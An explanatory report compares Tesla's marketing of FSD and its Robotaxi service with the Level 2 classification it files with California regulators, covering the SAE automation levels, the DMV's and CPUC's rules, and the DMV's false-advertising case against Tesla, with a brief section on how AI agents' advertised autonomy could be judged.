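# Gaps between marketed AI autonomy and regulatory classification

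## How autonomy is classified and why customers and regulators read different descriptions

Many companies now sell products, from cars to software, with claims about how much the products can do without a person. A product's marketed autonomy is what its name, advertisements and executives' public statements lead customers to think it can do alone. Regulators work from its regulatory class, the legal category that decides which permits, reports and duties apply. The two can differ widely for the same product, sometimes in ways that mislead people and sometimes because customers and regulators wanted answers to different questions. Cars are the best starting point because they have a standard scale of automation and statutes that refer to it.

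In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells a car feature that steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets while the driver watches. It advertises the feature under a name that suggests the car drives itself, and the advertisement shows a driver with both hands in their lap. In the owner's manual, the manufacturer tells drivers to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In a state filing, it describes the feature as a driver-assistance system that falls outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. The terms of service, which the customer accepts by tapping a screen, make the customer responsible for every trip.

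The last three documents are consistent, and all of them may be accurate. But the buyer sees the advertisement before paying, may open the manual later, and will probably never see the filing. The name and classification of a real product show the same pattern. Tesla (2025) told California's Public Utilities Commission that "FSD (Supervised)", short for Full Self-Driving, is a Level 2 system and that state law excludes such systems from its definition of autonomous vehicles.

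### The SAE levels

"Level 2" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International is a professional association of vehicle engineers, and the standard is voluntary unless a legislature adopts it. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and describes how a person and a vehicle divide the work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for and reacting to whatever is on the road. For most purposes, it is enough to know who watches the road while the system is running and who has to respond when something goes wrong.

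| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who must respond when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance (steering or speed, not both) | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation (steering and speed) | The driver | The driver, immediately |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system | A person, when the system asks or a fault is evident |
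| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system | The system, within set operating conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system | The system, wherever a typical driver could drive |

The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 system can do all the steering and braking, but the driver must still watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the person may fall asleep, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop without help. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. SAE reserves the name "Driver Assistance" for Level 1, but manufacturers and regulators commonly use it for Level 2 products too.

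Each level describes a feature, not a whole car, so one vehicle can offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a parking garage. The scale doesn't rank technical quality, although a customer could easily think it does. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic in bad weather needs far more capable technology. SAE also rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5" because they would make it unclear who is supposed to be watching.

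### Design intent

An outsider cannot establish a feature's level by riding in the car. The heading of clause 8.2 in J3016 begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured, and Reflect the Design Intent", and goes on to name the manufacturer as the party that defines this intent. SAE's reason is that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify a level. Seeing how the feature behaves on certain roads does not show which duties the manufacturer left with the driver.

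The same heading was already in the 2018 edition, which *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes. A standards retailer's catalogue lists SAE International's April 2021 text as the current edition. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent document, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists as due for revision, so the clause could change.

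SAE gives examples of the rule. A Level 5 feature stays Level 5 even if there is one road it cannot handle. A person who dozes off while using a Level 3 system still has the duty to respond. A company testing a feature designed for Level 4 cannot call it Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it.

The first two examples concern poor performance by the system and by the user. SAE International does not explicitly address a feature that performs better than its level demands, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If a Level 2 feature completes a thousand trips without a touch from the driver, it remains Level 2 as long as the manufacturer designs it for supervision and instructs drivers to supervise. To change the level, the manufacturer has to reassign the driver's duties.

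SAE also notes, however, that a Level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, and will fail to handle some of them. On a strict reading, a feature that could handle everything within its operating conditions would not fit Level 2, whatever its manufacturer intended. But proving that it could handle everything would require the complete test that SAE considers impossible, so in practice the manufacturer still decides the level.

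Under J3016, the division of roles depends on both the system's design and the instructions to the user. A manual that tells the driver to watch the road therefore helps make the feature Level 2, while advertising has no effect on the level. Yet a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to the average driver, according to guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026).

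### California's definition and what it triggers

California wrote the SAE levels into its Vehicle Code. The statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, defines "autonomous technology" as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". An "autonomous vehicle" is one that has this technology built in and meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The statute excludes vehicles with features such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping if those features cannot, alone or together, drive without a person's control or monitoring.

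The first step and the exclusion depend on what the technology can do, while the second step uses a level that the manufacturer assigns. For most products the answers agree, but they could differ for a feature that usually works without human help but that its manufacturer designs for supervision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed part of this problem in rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt*, the class covers a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. Officials may use any relevant information to decide, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. The DMV can therefore consider the manufacturer's own label without being bound by it. It is uncertain how far the DMV will go against a manufacturer that insists on Level 2, since the rules still refer to J3016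 and its clause on design intent.

A manufacturer whose vehicle falls in the class must, among other things:

- **Obtain permits in stages.** Testing starts with a driver in the seat, continues without one, and only then can the company apply for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the distance at each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It may not charge the public for rides during testing.
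- **Report data.** This covers collisions, miles traveled, system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in a traffic lane. The car must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must survive for three years.
- **Show that it can pay.** The company needs insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million.
- **Answer for traffic violations.** Since July 1, 2026, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which normally has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV.

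Robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new DMV rules left unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The maker of a driver-assistance feature needs none of the autonomous-vehicle permits, but it is still subject to some reporting because NHTSA collects reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 systems.

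Responsibility for a crash is only loosely tied to the vehicle's class. The statute defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage, but it does not settle who pays damages. A notice of noncompliance creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. SAE cautions that its roles describe technical operation, not legal duties.

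Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, proposed a scheme in which the human is fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, shares responsibility at Level 3 and has none for the driving at Levels 4 and 5. But Mukherjee and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, write that neither negligence law nor product liability law gives a settled way to divide blame between driver and computer at Level 2. A lower classification does let a manufacturer argue that a person had agreed to watch the road and failed to do so.

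### Incentives on each side

A seller therefore has reasons to describe a car as more autonomous to customers than to regulators. Customers will pay more for a car that frees their time and attention. Permits cost money and delay a launch, and detailed reports expose failures to rivals and journalists. Canellas and Haga write that drivers buy "the fantasy of being a passenger" but remain, in the manufacturer's eyes, fully liable.

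Regulators have reasons to accept design intent as a basis for classification. The manufacturer knows the design best, and a class that changed with every software update would leave drivers unsure whether they still had to watch the road. A manufacturer may file a system as Level 2, which keeps the driver in charge, because it worries about rare errors or because it wants to avoid scrutiny, and the filing alone does not show which.

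In 2020, the researcher Liza Dixon coined the term "autonowashing" for presenting a supervised system as more autonomous than it is. Vague vocabulary makes this easier. SAE International advises against both "autonomous" and "self-driving" as technical terms. People use "self-driving" to mean that no driver is present, that the occupant is not driving, or that the system does any part of the driving. A buyer can therefore think a car needs no driver when the seller means only that the system does some of the driving.

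### When advertising becomes deceptive

Whether an advertisement is deceptive depends on what customers understand it to mean, so it cannot be determined from the system's SAE level. The basic American test comes from a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.

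To apply the first part, the FTC looks at the net impression, meaning what an ordinary customer understands from the advertisement as a whole. The product name, the pictures and any important omissions all count. An advertisement can mislead even if each sentence is literally true, and the FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. State law adds other prohibitions. California, for example, bans untrue or misleading advertising in general and has a specific ban for vehicle advertisements.

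A claim is material if it is likely to affect which products customers buy or how they use them. A claim about whether the driver must watch the road seems to qualify easily. It affects what the feature is worth, and a buyer who wrongly believes the car doesn't need supervision may look away at speed.

Sellers usually reply that they disclosed the limits. A disclosure can qualify a claim if customers will notice and understand it before they buy. It cannot make up for a headline that it contradicts, and small type at the foot of a page does little to offset a large product name. Most buyers won't see a warning in the manual until after the sale. A qualifier inside the name, like Tesla's "(Supervised)", is harder to judge. Customers are unlikely to miss it, so the dispute is over what they think the word requires of them.

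A manufacturer can therefore classify a feature correctly as Level 2 and still advertise it deceptively, and the accurate filing is no defense. A misleading advertisement also does not prove that the filing was wrong.

### AI agents have no official class

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited instruction. A coding agent, for instance, might read a company's files, change several of them, run the tests and fix what failed before a person looks at the result. Developers advertise these products partly by how long they can work alone.

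No general law assigns autonomy levels to AI agents. Researchers have proposed scales, but none has the legal role that J3016 has in California. The European Union's AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, but sorts systems largely by their risks and the provider's intended purpose for them.

Agents often have no official classification to compare with their advertising, so the comparison has to be between the developer's own documents. A launch announcement might describe an agent that worked unattended for a full day. The terms of service for the same agent might require customers to check its output, and a safety report might conclude that the model cannot carry out some dangerous project without human help.

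These statements can all be true. The announcement concerns a task the agent finished, the terms concern who is liable for mistakes, and the safety report concerns a particular kind of harm. An agent that completes nine out of ten long tasks is highly capable, but its customer still has to review all ten if nothing identifies the failure. The announcement becomes a problem when it leads customers to believe they can skip that review. The FTC's test covers that situation without any scale of autonomy, because it depends on what a reasonable customer would understand.

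## What Tesla tells California's regulators and what it tells riders

Since 2020, Tesla has told California officials that its software needs a driver's supervision, while its chief executive has told the public that its cars would soon drive themselves. The earliest documents are letters to the DMV about City Streets, a feature that steers, brakes and turns on urban roads. Tesla released a test version to a small group of customers in October 2020. If the feature had made their cars autonomous vehicles, Tesla would have needed permits.

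Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, answered the DMV's questions that November and December, writing that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving was an autonomous system. City Streets could not recognize or respond to some hazards, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver had to watch for them. Tesla did not expect this to change much before the general release and told the DMV that the final version would also be Level 2.

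Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was making very different forecasts. In a December 2020 interview, he said he was "extremely confident" that Tesla would achieve full autonomy and release it to customers the next year. In January 2021, he told investors that within the year the cars would be able to drive themselves more reliably than a human.

DMV staff discussed these forecasts with Tesla on a call in March 2021. According to the DMV's memo of the call, CJ Moore, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said that a tweet by Musk did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. The memo also records that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, that Tesla could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of the year, and that moving to a higher level would require reducing driver interventions to about one every one or two million miles.

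The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because Musk was predicting a future product and Williams was mostly describing a current one. But Williams's letters also contained a much more cautious forecast. A customer deciding in January 2021 whether to pay $10,000 for Full Self-Driving had heard only Musk's forecast.

### The Bay Area service

In July 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver sits behind the wheel on every trip. Tesla runs the service on a charter-party carrier permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the kind limousine companies use (EVXL, *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, 2026).

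On August 28, 2025, the CPUC opened rulemaking 25-08-013 on autonomous passenger services. Its scope included driver-assistance systems (CPUC, 2025), which gave Tesla a reason to explain in writing what its cars do. In comments filed that October, Tesla (2025) wrote that a Level 2 system "does not make a vehicle autonomous". Tesla had completed more than 40,000 rides by then, nearly all of which used FSD (Supervised) at some point. In January, Tesla (2026) added that it did not have the permits to run autonomous rides in California.

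Customers book these rides in Tesla's Robotaxi app. Tesla uses the same name for its service in Austin, Texas, which it describes to regulators as autonomous. In its CPUC filings, Tesla calls the app "Tesla's rideshare mobile application". The CPUC first discussed the Robotaxi name in connection with more advanced cars. Its draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* mentions Tesla's proposed "Robotaxi" model under Levels 4 and 5 and covers Level 2 separately.

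On a July 2025 call, Musk told investors that autonomous ride-hailing would probably reach half of the US population by the end of the year. On the October 22 call, nine days before Tesla's first filing in the rulemaking, he lowered the forecast to eight to ten metropolitan areas and said that Tesla expected to remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin. An investor who followed both calls would have known that people were still supervising the cars, but a Bay Area customer who saw only the app's name might not have.

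Tesla's best defense is that it tells riders about the system before they book. Customers must accept the terms of service when they sign up, and the app alerts them that the ride will use "Tesla's Level 2 ADAS, FSD (Supervised)". ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system. This disclosure comes earlier than a warning in an owner's manual would, and riders can see the driver when the car arrives. But many riders won't know these terms, and someone who doesn't know what Level 2 means could think the driver is just a precaution in a car that already drives itself.

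That mistake is probably less dangerous for a passenger than for an owner, because the passenger has no duty to watch the road. It could still affect which service a person chooses, or what they later believe about the Teslas sold to consumers.

### What turns on the class

The CPUC explained in its draft order why a Level 2 service falls outside both the DMV's autonomous-vehicle rules and its own. Level 2 cars are not eligible for the DMV's permits, and the CPUC's autonomous programs are open only to companies that hold one.

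| | Driverless paid service, such as Waymo's | Tesla's Bay Area service |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Charter-party permit, DMV autonomous permit and CPUC autonomous authorization | Charter-party permit |
| Expanding to new areas | CPUC must approve an updated safety plan | No approval specific to automation |
| Passenger safety plan | Required | Not required |
| Regular trip data under the autonomous program | Required | Not required |
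| If the DMV suspends the autonomous permit | CPUC authorization stops automatically | Does not apply |

The CPUC (2026) approved one of Waymo's filings under this system on August 14, 2026. Waymo is Tesla's main rival in California.

The data requirement may matter most to outsiders who want to judge the two services. In its November 2025 reply, Tesla said the quarterly reports contain trip times and locations, miles traveled, vehicle identification numbers, environmental impact and wheelchair accessibility. Companies must also report the date, time, place and type of each collision, and any citation. In 2024, the CPUC added "stoppage events", in which a driverless car gets stuck, according to Teslarati. Tesla submits none of this for its Bay Area rides, EVXL reported.

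A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 shows why the difference matters. Waymo's cars send remote staff a confirmation request before crossing an intersection with dead traffic lights. The staff received more requests than they could handle, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Tesla told the CPUC that it completed all its rides that day without interruption. It credited its software, which treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, and noted that the driver could take over at any time.

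Tesla was comparing a supervised system with an unsupervised one. Its drivers could have taken over at any difficult intersection, and its filing does not include how often they did. Without that count, the day's record cannot show whether Tesla's software would have handled those intersections without them.

The same problem affects the safety figures Tesla gave in October. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for customers using Autopilot technology, against one per 702,000 miles for US drivers generally. The first figure measures a human and a computer driving together, so it may support the use of driver assistance but is little evidence of how safe driverless operation would be. A fair comparison would also need to adjust for differences in the two groups' cars and roads, and for Tesla counting crashes differently from the government.

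A company in the autonomous class can also lose permission quickly. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's autonomous vehicles from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV has no autonomous permit to restrict for Tesla's supervised rides, as one would expect if a human driver really is in control. Tesla can therefore also gather experience and build a customer base under the Robotaxi name while Waymo bears the burdens of the stricter class.

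### Uber's and Waymo's proposals

Two competitors asked the CPUC to narrow the difference. Uber, which offers Waymo rides through its app in some cities, proposed rules on how Level 2 carriers describe their vehicles, to protect passengers from misleading claims. Waymo asked for three things:

- Level 2 carriers should file the same quarterly reports as companies that run autonomous cars with a driver on board.
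- They should notify riders and obtain their consent before any trip in a Level 2 vehicle.
- They should not be allowed to market a Level 2 service as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi".

Both companies would benefit from a tighter rule on Tesla, but that doesn't make the proposals wrong. Neither argued that Tesla's cars belonged in the autonomous class. Waymo accepted that a Level 2 system needs a human supervisor, and Tesla used this to argue against identical reporting duties.

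On names, Tesla replied that California already bans misleading advertising. It cited a DMV regulation on statements about autonomous technology, a Vehicle Code section on vehicle advertisements, and two general consumer laws, one of which carries up to six months in jail. In February, Tesla (2026) repeated this argument against Waymo's list of banned words and added that a CPUC rule would exceed the Commission's jurisdiction over autonomous vehicles.

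Tesla argued in these filings that other agencies and laws could deal with the use of the word "robotaxi." It did not argue that the word accurately describes its California service. Other agencies and laws can address the issue, but a general ban on misleading statements requires someone to bring a case and prove that a particular statement misleads. The DMV's false-advertising case over the names Tesla used to sell its cars took more than three years to reach a decision. A list of forbidden words would be faster to apply, but it could also prohibit uses that mislead nobody.

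The CPUC had also asked how to make sure passengers understand the difference between a Level 2 service and an autonomous one. Tesla answered that the two separate regulatory frameworks already make the distinction clear to consumers. This argument is weak because very few people check a taxi company's permit before they book a ride. The wording was confusing even within the proceeding, where the CPUC itself described Tesla in its questions as a "drivered vehicle offering an AV/driverless feature".

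Tesla supports telling customers in advance that a driver may use Level 2 technology, but opposes requiring the driver or company to obtain their consent again before the system is switched on. Tesla argued that the driver decides when to engage a Level 2 system under the SAE standard, and that a consent rule would take that decision away. In later filings, it added that consent could confuse liability and could be difficult to obtain from some passengers with disabilities or limited English.

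The SAE argument is somewhat persuasive against a rule that makes a driver ask in the middle of a trip, but less so against Waymo's proposal, which is about consent before the trip begins. If a rider agreed, the driver could still switch the system off or never switch it on. Tesla also says its drivers should respect a request for manual driving at the start of a ride, so it already accepts that a passenger can influence the choice.

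Tesla argued that quarterly reports would treat different technologies as the same, give the CPUC large amounts of data of little value, and discourage carriers from using systems that save lives. It said the CPUC could instead ask about particular trips and consult the federal database for serious crashes.

Neither requests about individual trips nor crash reports would give the CPUC what Waymo's reports provide. A request about a trip works only if the CPUC already knows that something happened, and crash reports omit the total miles and trips needed to calculate a crash rate. If the full set of reports is too much for a supervised service, the CPUC could ask for a shorter one covering miles, collisions and driver interventions.

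Tesla's jurisdiction argument concerns only the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. The Commission separately has the power to "supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier", a category that includes Tesla. In its February reply, Tesla seems to allow for such regulation, since it accepts reasonable rules on Level 2 if the CPUC considers them outside this rulemaking. Tesla also endorsed a statement by Lyft, another ride-hailing company, that Level 2 cars should stay outside the autonomous programs.

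### What the CPUC has decided

The CPUC asked about Level 2 from the beginning, with seven questions in its draft order covering driver training, passenger consent, insurance and other safeguards. In January 2026, the judge in the case asked what rules the CPUC should set for names such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving".

The Commission then divided the work into tracks. Commissioner Matthew Baker set the issues for the first track on April 14, 2026, according to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) in a separate case about Waymo and unaccompanied children. On September 4, Baker published a proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). It covers exemptions, the return of suspended permits, public disclosure of where and when autonomous cars operate, airports, and new vehicle types. It contains no rule on Level 2 systems or on what a carrier may call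 its service. According to the draft, the only first-track issue left is whether autonomous cars may carry unaccompanied children.

The draft had no legal effect until the commissioners voted, which could happen on October 8 at the earliest. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, describes a December 2026 decision that made airport service easier for holders of autonomous permits. The decision matches the draft's subject, but the article is weak evidence that the CPUC adopted the draft, or in what form. The article also reports that Tesla is on none of the CPUC's four lists of autonomous permit holders and has served San José's airport with human drivers since October 2025.

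The CPUC therefore appears not to have decided how Level 2 can be marketed. The draft would keep the rulemaking open, so the CPUC could return to the question in a later track or, as Tesla prefers, in a separate proceeding. Until it does, Tesla can keep the Robotaxi name in California unless another agency or a court stops it.

### Austin, Nevada and the Cybercab

Tesla describes its Texas service very differently, telling the CPUC in a footnote to its February filing that it has operated "an autonomous rideshare service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025". Tesla has remote operators in Austin and backup operators in the Bay Area. EVXL reported that the same filing classified both the Austin and Bay Area services as Level 2, but Tesla's footnote contradicts this for Austin.

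When the Austin service opened, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee on board. Texas did not require a state permit for driverless rides when the service started, so Tesla could call the service autonomous without going through a permit process like California's.

Both descriptions can be correct. A safety monitor does not turn a Level 4 feature into Level 2, and a manufacturer can offer two versions of similar software with different duties for the human. But the comparison shows how much the classification depends on Tesla's own choice. The driverless rides in Texas could be evidence if California's DMV reviewed how Tesla classifies its cars, but the DMV would have to establish how closely the software in the two states matches.

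Nevada approved a Tesla service in August 2026. Reports of the fleet size conflict, with some giving 5,000 vehicles and others 10. The larger number could be an eventual maximum and the smaller a first stage, but confirming that requires checking the terms of Nevada's order. Neither figure shows how many cars Tesla has on the road.

In September 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car that it had unveiled in 2024 without a steering wheel or pedals. With that design, nobody in the car can do the job of a Level 2 driver, so Tesla could not put it into service in California as it did its current cars, with a driver and a charter-party permit.

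In October 2025, Tesla asked the CPUC to let "purpose-built" autonomous vehicles carry passengers on manufacturer's license plates during the pilot program, and to drop inspections of controls that such cars don't have. The September draft would grant much of this. Tesla also asked the CPUC to allow privately owned Level 4 and 5 cars in ride services, an idea Musk has promoted to buyers for years. In these requests, Tesla accepts that the cars would need autonomous permits from both the DMV and the CPUC.

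### Federal crash reports and NHTSA's warning

The classification also affects what federal regulators learn. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is in use or shortly afterward. For Level 2 systems, they must report crashes that involve a death, an injury treated in hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage.

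Tesla reports its Bay Area crashes as Level 2 and its Austin crashes under the stricter category. By the end of October 2025, it had reported three crashes in the Bay Area. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind as it slowed down. Tesla concluded that its software had not caused any of them, which is plausible from the descriptions. But NHTSA might never hear about a minor Bay Area collision that Tesla would have to report in Austin, so comparing the raw totals would make the supervised Bay Area service look safer than it is.

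Regulators also depend on the manufacturer to send these reports on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

NHTSA had already raised the conflict between Tesla's public messages and its instructions to drivers. In May 2024, an agency official wrote to Tesla about posts it had shared on X. One was about a person who used Full Self-Driving to reach an emergency room while having a heart attack, and another described a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event. The official warned that such posts could lead people to see the system "as a Chauffeur or robotaxi" rather than as driver assistance that needs constant attention, and asked Tesla to reconsider its communications.

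Tesla later told the CPUC that its manual, by contrast, tells drivers not to rely on the system to alert them, because they may need to intervene without warning. A driver having a heart attack cannot intervene. By sharing the story, Tesla promoted a use that its instructions rule out, even if the story is true and the software helped save a life.

NHTSA published the letter in November 2024, a few weeks after opening an investigation into Full Self-Driving crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. The agency can investigate safety defects and order recalls, but it has much less power over advertising. In the letter, it asked, but did not order, Tesla to change its posts.

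## California's false-advertising case against Tesla

NHTSA could only ask Tesla to change its public messages, but California's DMV can seek to suspend or revoke the separate state licenses Tesla needs to build and sell cars in California if its advertising is misleading. The DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in May 2021, two months after its call with the company about Musk's forecasts, and reached a decision four and a half years later. Tesla then stopped using one product name, kept a qualifier on another, and sued the agency.

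### The accusations

On July 28, 2022, the DMV served two accusations, the formal charges that open a license case. One was against Tesla's manufacturer license and the other against its dealer license. In the dealer case, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) objected to four things that Tesla had published, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

- The name "Autopilot".
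- The label "Full Self-Driving Capability".
- A sentence about a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".
- A description of such a trip. The owner gets in and names a destination, or says nothing and lets the car choose one from a calendar. At the other end, the owner steps out at the entrance while the car goes to park itself, and a tap on a phone brings it back.

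The DMV relied on three provisions. Section 11713(a) of the Vehicle Code bans untrue or misleading statements in vehicle advertisements. Section 260.00 of the DMV's regulations covers advertised statements that have no basis in fact. Section 1770(a)(5) of the Civil Code prohibits sellers from claiming characteristics that their goods do not have.

A more specific DMV regulation, section 228.28, covers statements about autonomous technology. The DMV did not cite it in the 2022 dealer accusation, although Tesla has since named it among the agency's powers. By July 2025, the DMV had expanded its legal basis to include section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, California's newer statute on naming driver-assistance features, according to *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* (Agraz, 2025).

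The California DMV has given two dates for these charges. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it wrote that it filed the accusations in November 2023, which conflicts with the service date on the 2022 document. The DMV was probably referring to an amended version. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reported that the agency filed an amended complaint that month, and the case's official title refers to a "First Amended Accusation".

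Tesla asked for the case to be dismissed. In June 2024, Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge at the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, refused because Tesla had not shown that the DMV would be unable to present any relevant evidence (Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024)). She did not yet decide which side was right. A judge in that office does so in a proposed decision after hearing both sides, and the agency can then adopt or change it.

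The hearing ran from July 21 to 25, 2025. Agraz reported that the DMV planned to call two witnesses, the officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert on automation who sits on an SAE standards committee. Matthew Benedetto, one of Tesla's lawyers, said at the hearing that cars with Full Self-Driving are "currently not capable of driving themselves", according to Webull. Both sides therefore agreed that the cars could not drive themselves, but they disagreed about what Tesla's advertising had led customers to believe.

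### Judge Cox's findings

Cox sent her proposed decision to the DMV on November 20, 2025, and it became public on December 16, when the agency adopted her findings. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the decision on each term. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject, so its quotations are better evidence than its characterizations.

Cox was harsher about Full Self-Driving, finding the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person could think the name meant the car fully drives itself. That argument is awkward for a company that charged thousands of dollars for the product, because it depends on buyers having ignored the name.

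"Autopilot" was a closer question. Tesla has long maintained that the word refers to an airplane's autopilot, which does much of the flying while a pilot remains in charge. Cox accepted that the name was not unambiguously false, but she placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of sellers who choose an ambiguous word so they can mislead customers and later deny that they meant to. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot did not need their constant, undivided attention.

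The airplane comparison is accurate but could mislead car buyers, most of whom have never flown a plane. They may know only that an autopilot lets the pilot do something else for a while, which a Level 2 driver cannot do.

Cox also considered the sentence about trips with "no action required" and marketing text suggesting that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy. This text may have done more harm than either name, because a customer unsure how literally to take "Full Self-Driving" could have read further and found Tesla confirming the literal meaning.

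### Tesla's defenses

Tesla's lawyers argued that the DMV took the company's statements out of context and ignored its warnings to buyers. One disclaimer, which the DMV recorded in June 2022, stated that the features then available "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla later argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing such warnings (heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

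If that is right, buyers saw the warnings in time. The DMV had already argued in its 2022 accusation that the disclaimer contradicted the claims and so could not cure them. Cox must have rejected Tesla's defense, since she found both names misleading despite the warnings. The FTC's approach to disclosures leads to the same result, because "active driver supervision" contradicts "no action required".

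Tesla argued that "capability" referred to the future. It said it had sold cars that would become able to drive themselves after software updates, and had never claimed that they already could. This argument has some merit, because many buyers knew they were paying partly for later improvements, and the disclaimer covered only the features available at the time. Cox rejected it because Tesla had used the present tense.

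The words "is designed to" are a further problem for Tesla because SAE levels depend on design intent. Tesla had written to the DMV in 2020 that even the final version of City Streets would be Level 2, but on its website it told customers that the system was designed for trips on which the driver did nothing. It is hard to see how both statements could accurately describe Tesla's intent. Tesla could reply that the letters covered one feature and the website a later product, but it did not draw that distinction in the sentence customers read.

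In December 2023, Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected the names and that California's rules on advertising autonomous vehicles restricted speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading" (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). The DMV replied in its July 2025 brief that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, and that a state agency cannot disregard a statute unless an appellate court has already found it unconstitutional.

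At the June 2024 hearing, Cox questioned whether Tesla's marketing was a free-speech matter at all (Brice, 2024, *Tesla's free speech argument against California DMV's false-advertising case questioned at administrative hearing*). Her later findings greatly weaken Tesla's free-speech argument. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that commercial speech receives no protection unless it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, so a name that is "unambiguously false" fails the first step of the test.

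Tesla has a better constitutional argument for "Autopilot". Two years after *Central Hudson*, in *In re R.M.J.*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not completely ban potentially misleading information if the advertiser could present it without deceiving people. Cox found "Autopilot" ambiguous, not plainly false. A court might ask why the DMV wanted Tesla to stop using the word instead of requiring a clear explanation beside it. The DMV can reply that Tesla had published explanations for years and that customers could still misunderstand the name.

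Tesla also claimed that the Seventh Amendment entitled it to a jury (Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025)). This claim looks weaker, because the Supreme Court has never applied that amendment to the states.

After the decision, Tesla said that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the company knew this. Several customers had already sued Tesla over what they paid for Full Self-Driving, so the statement can be true only of the DMV's own case.

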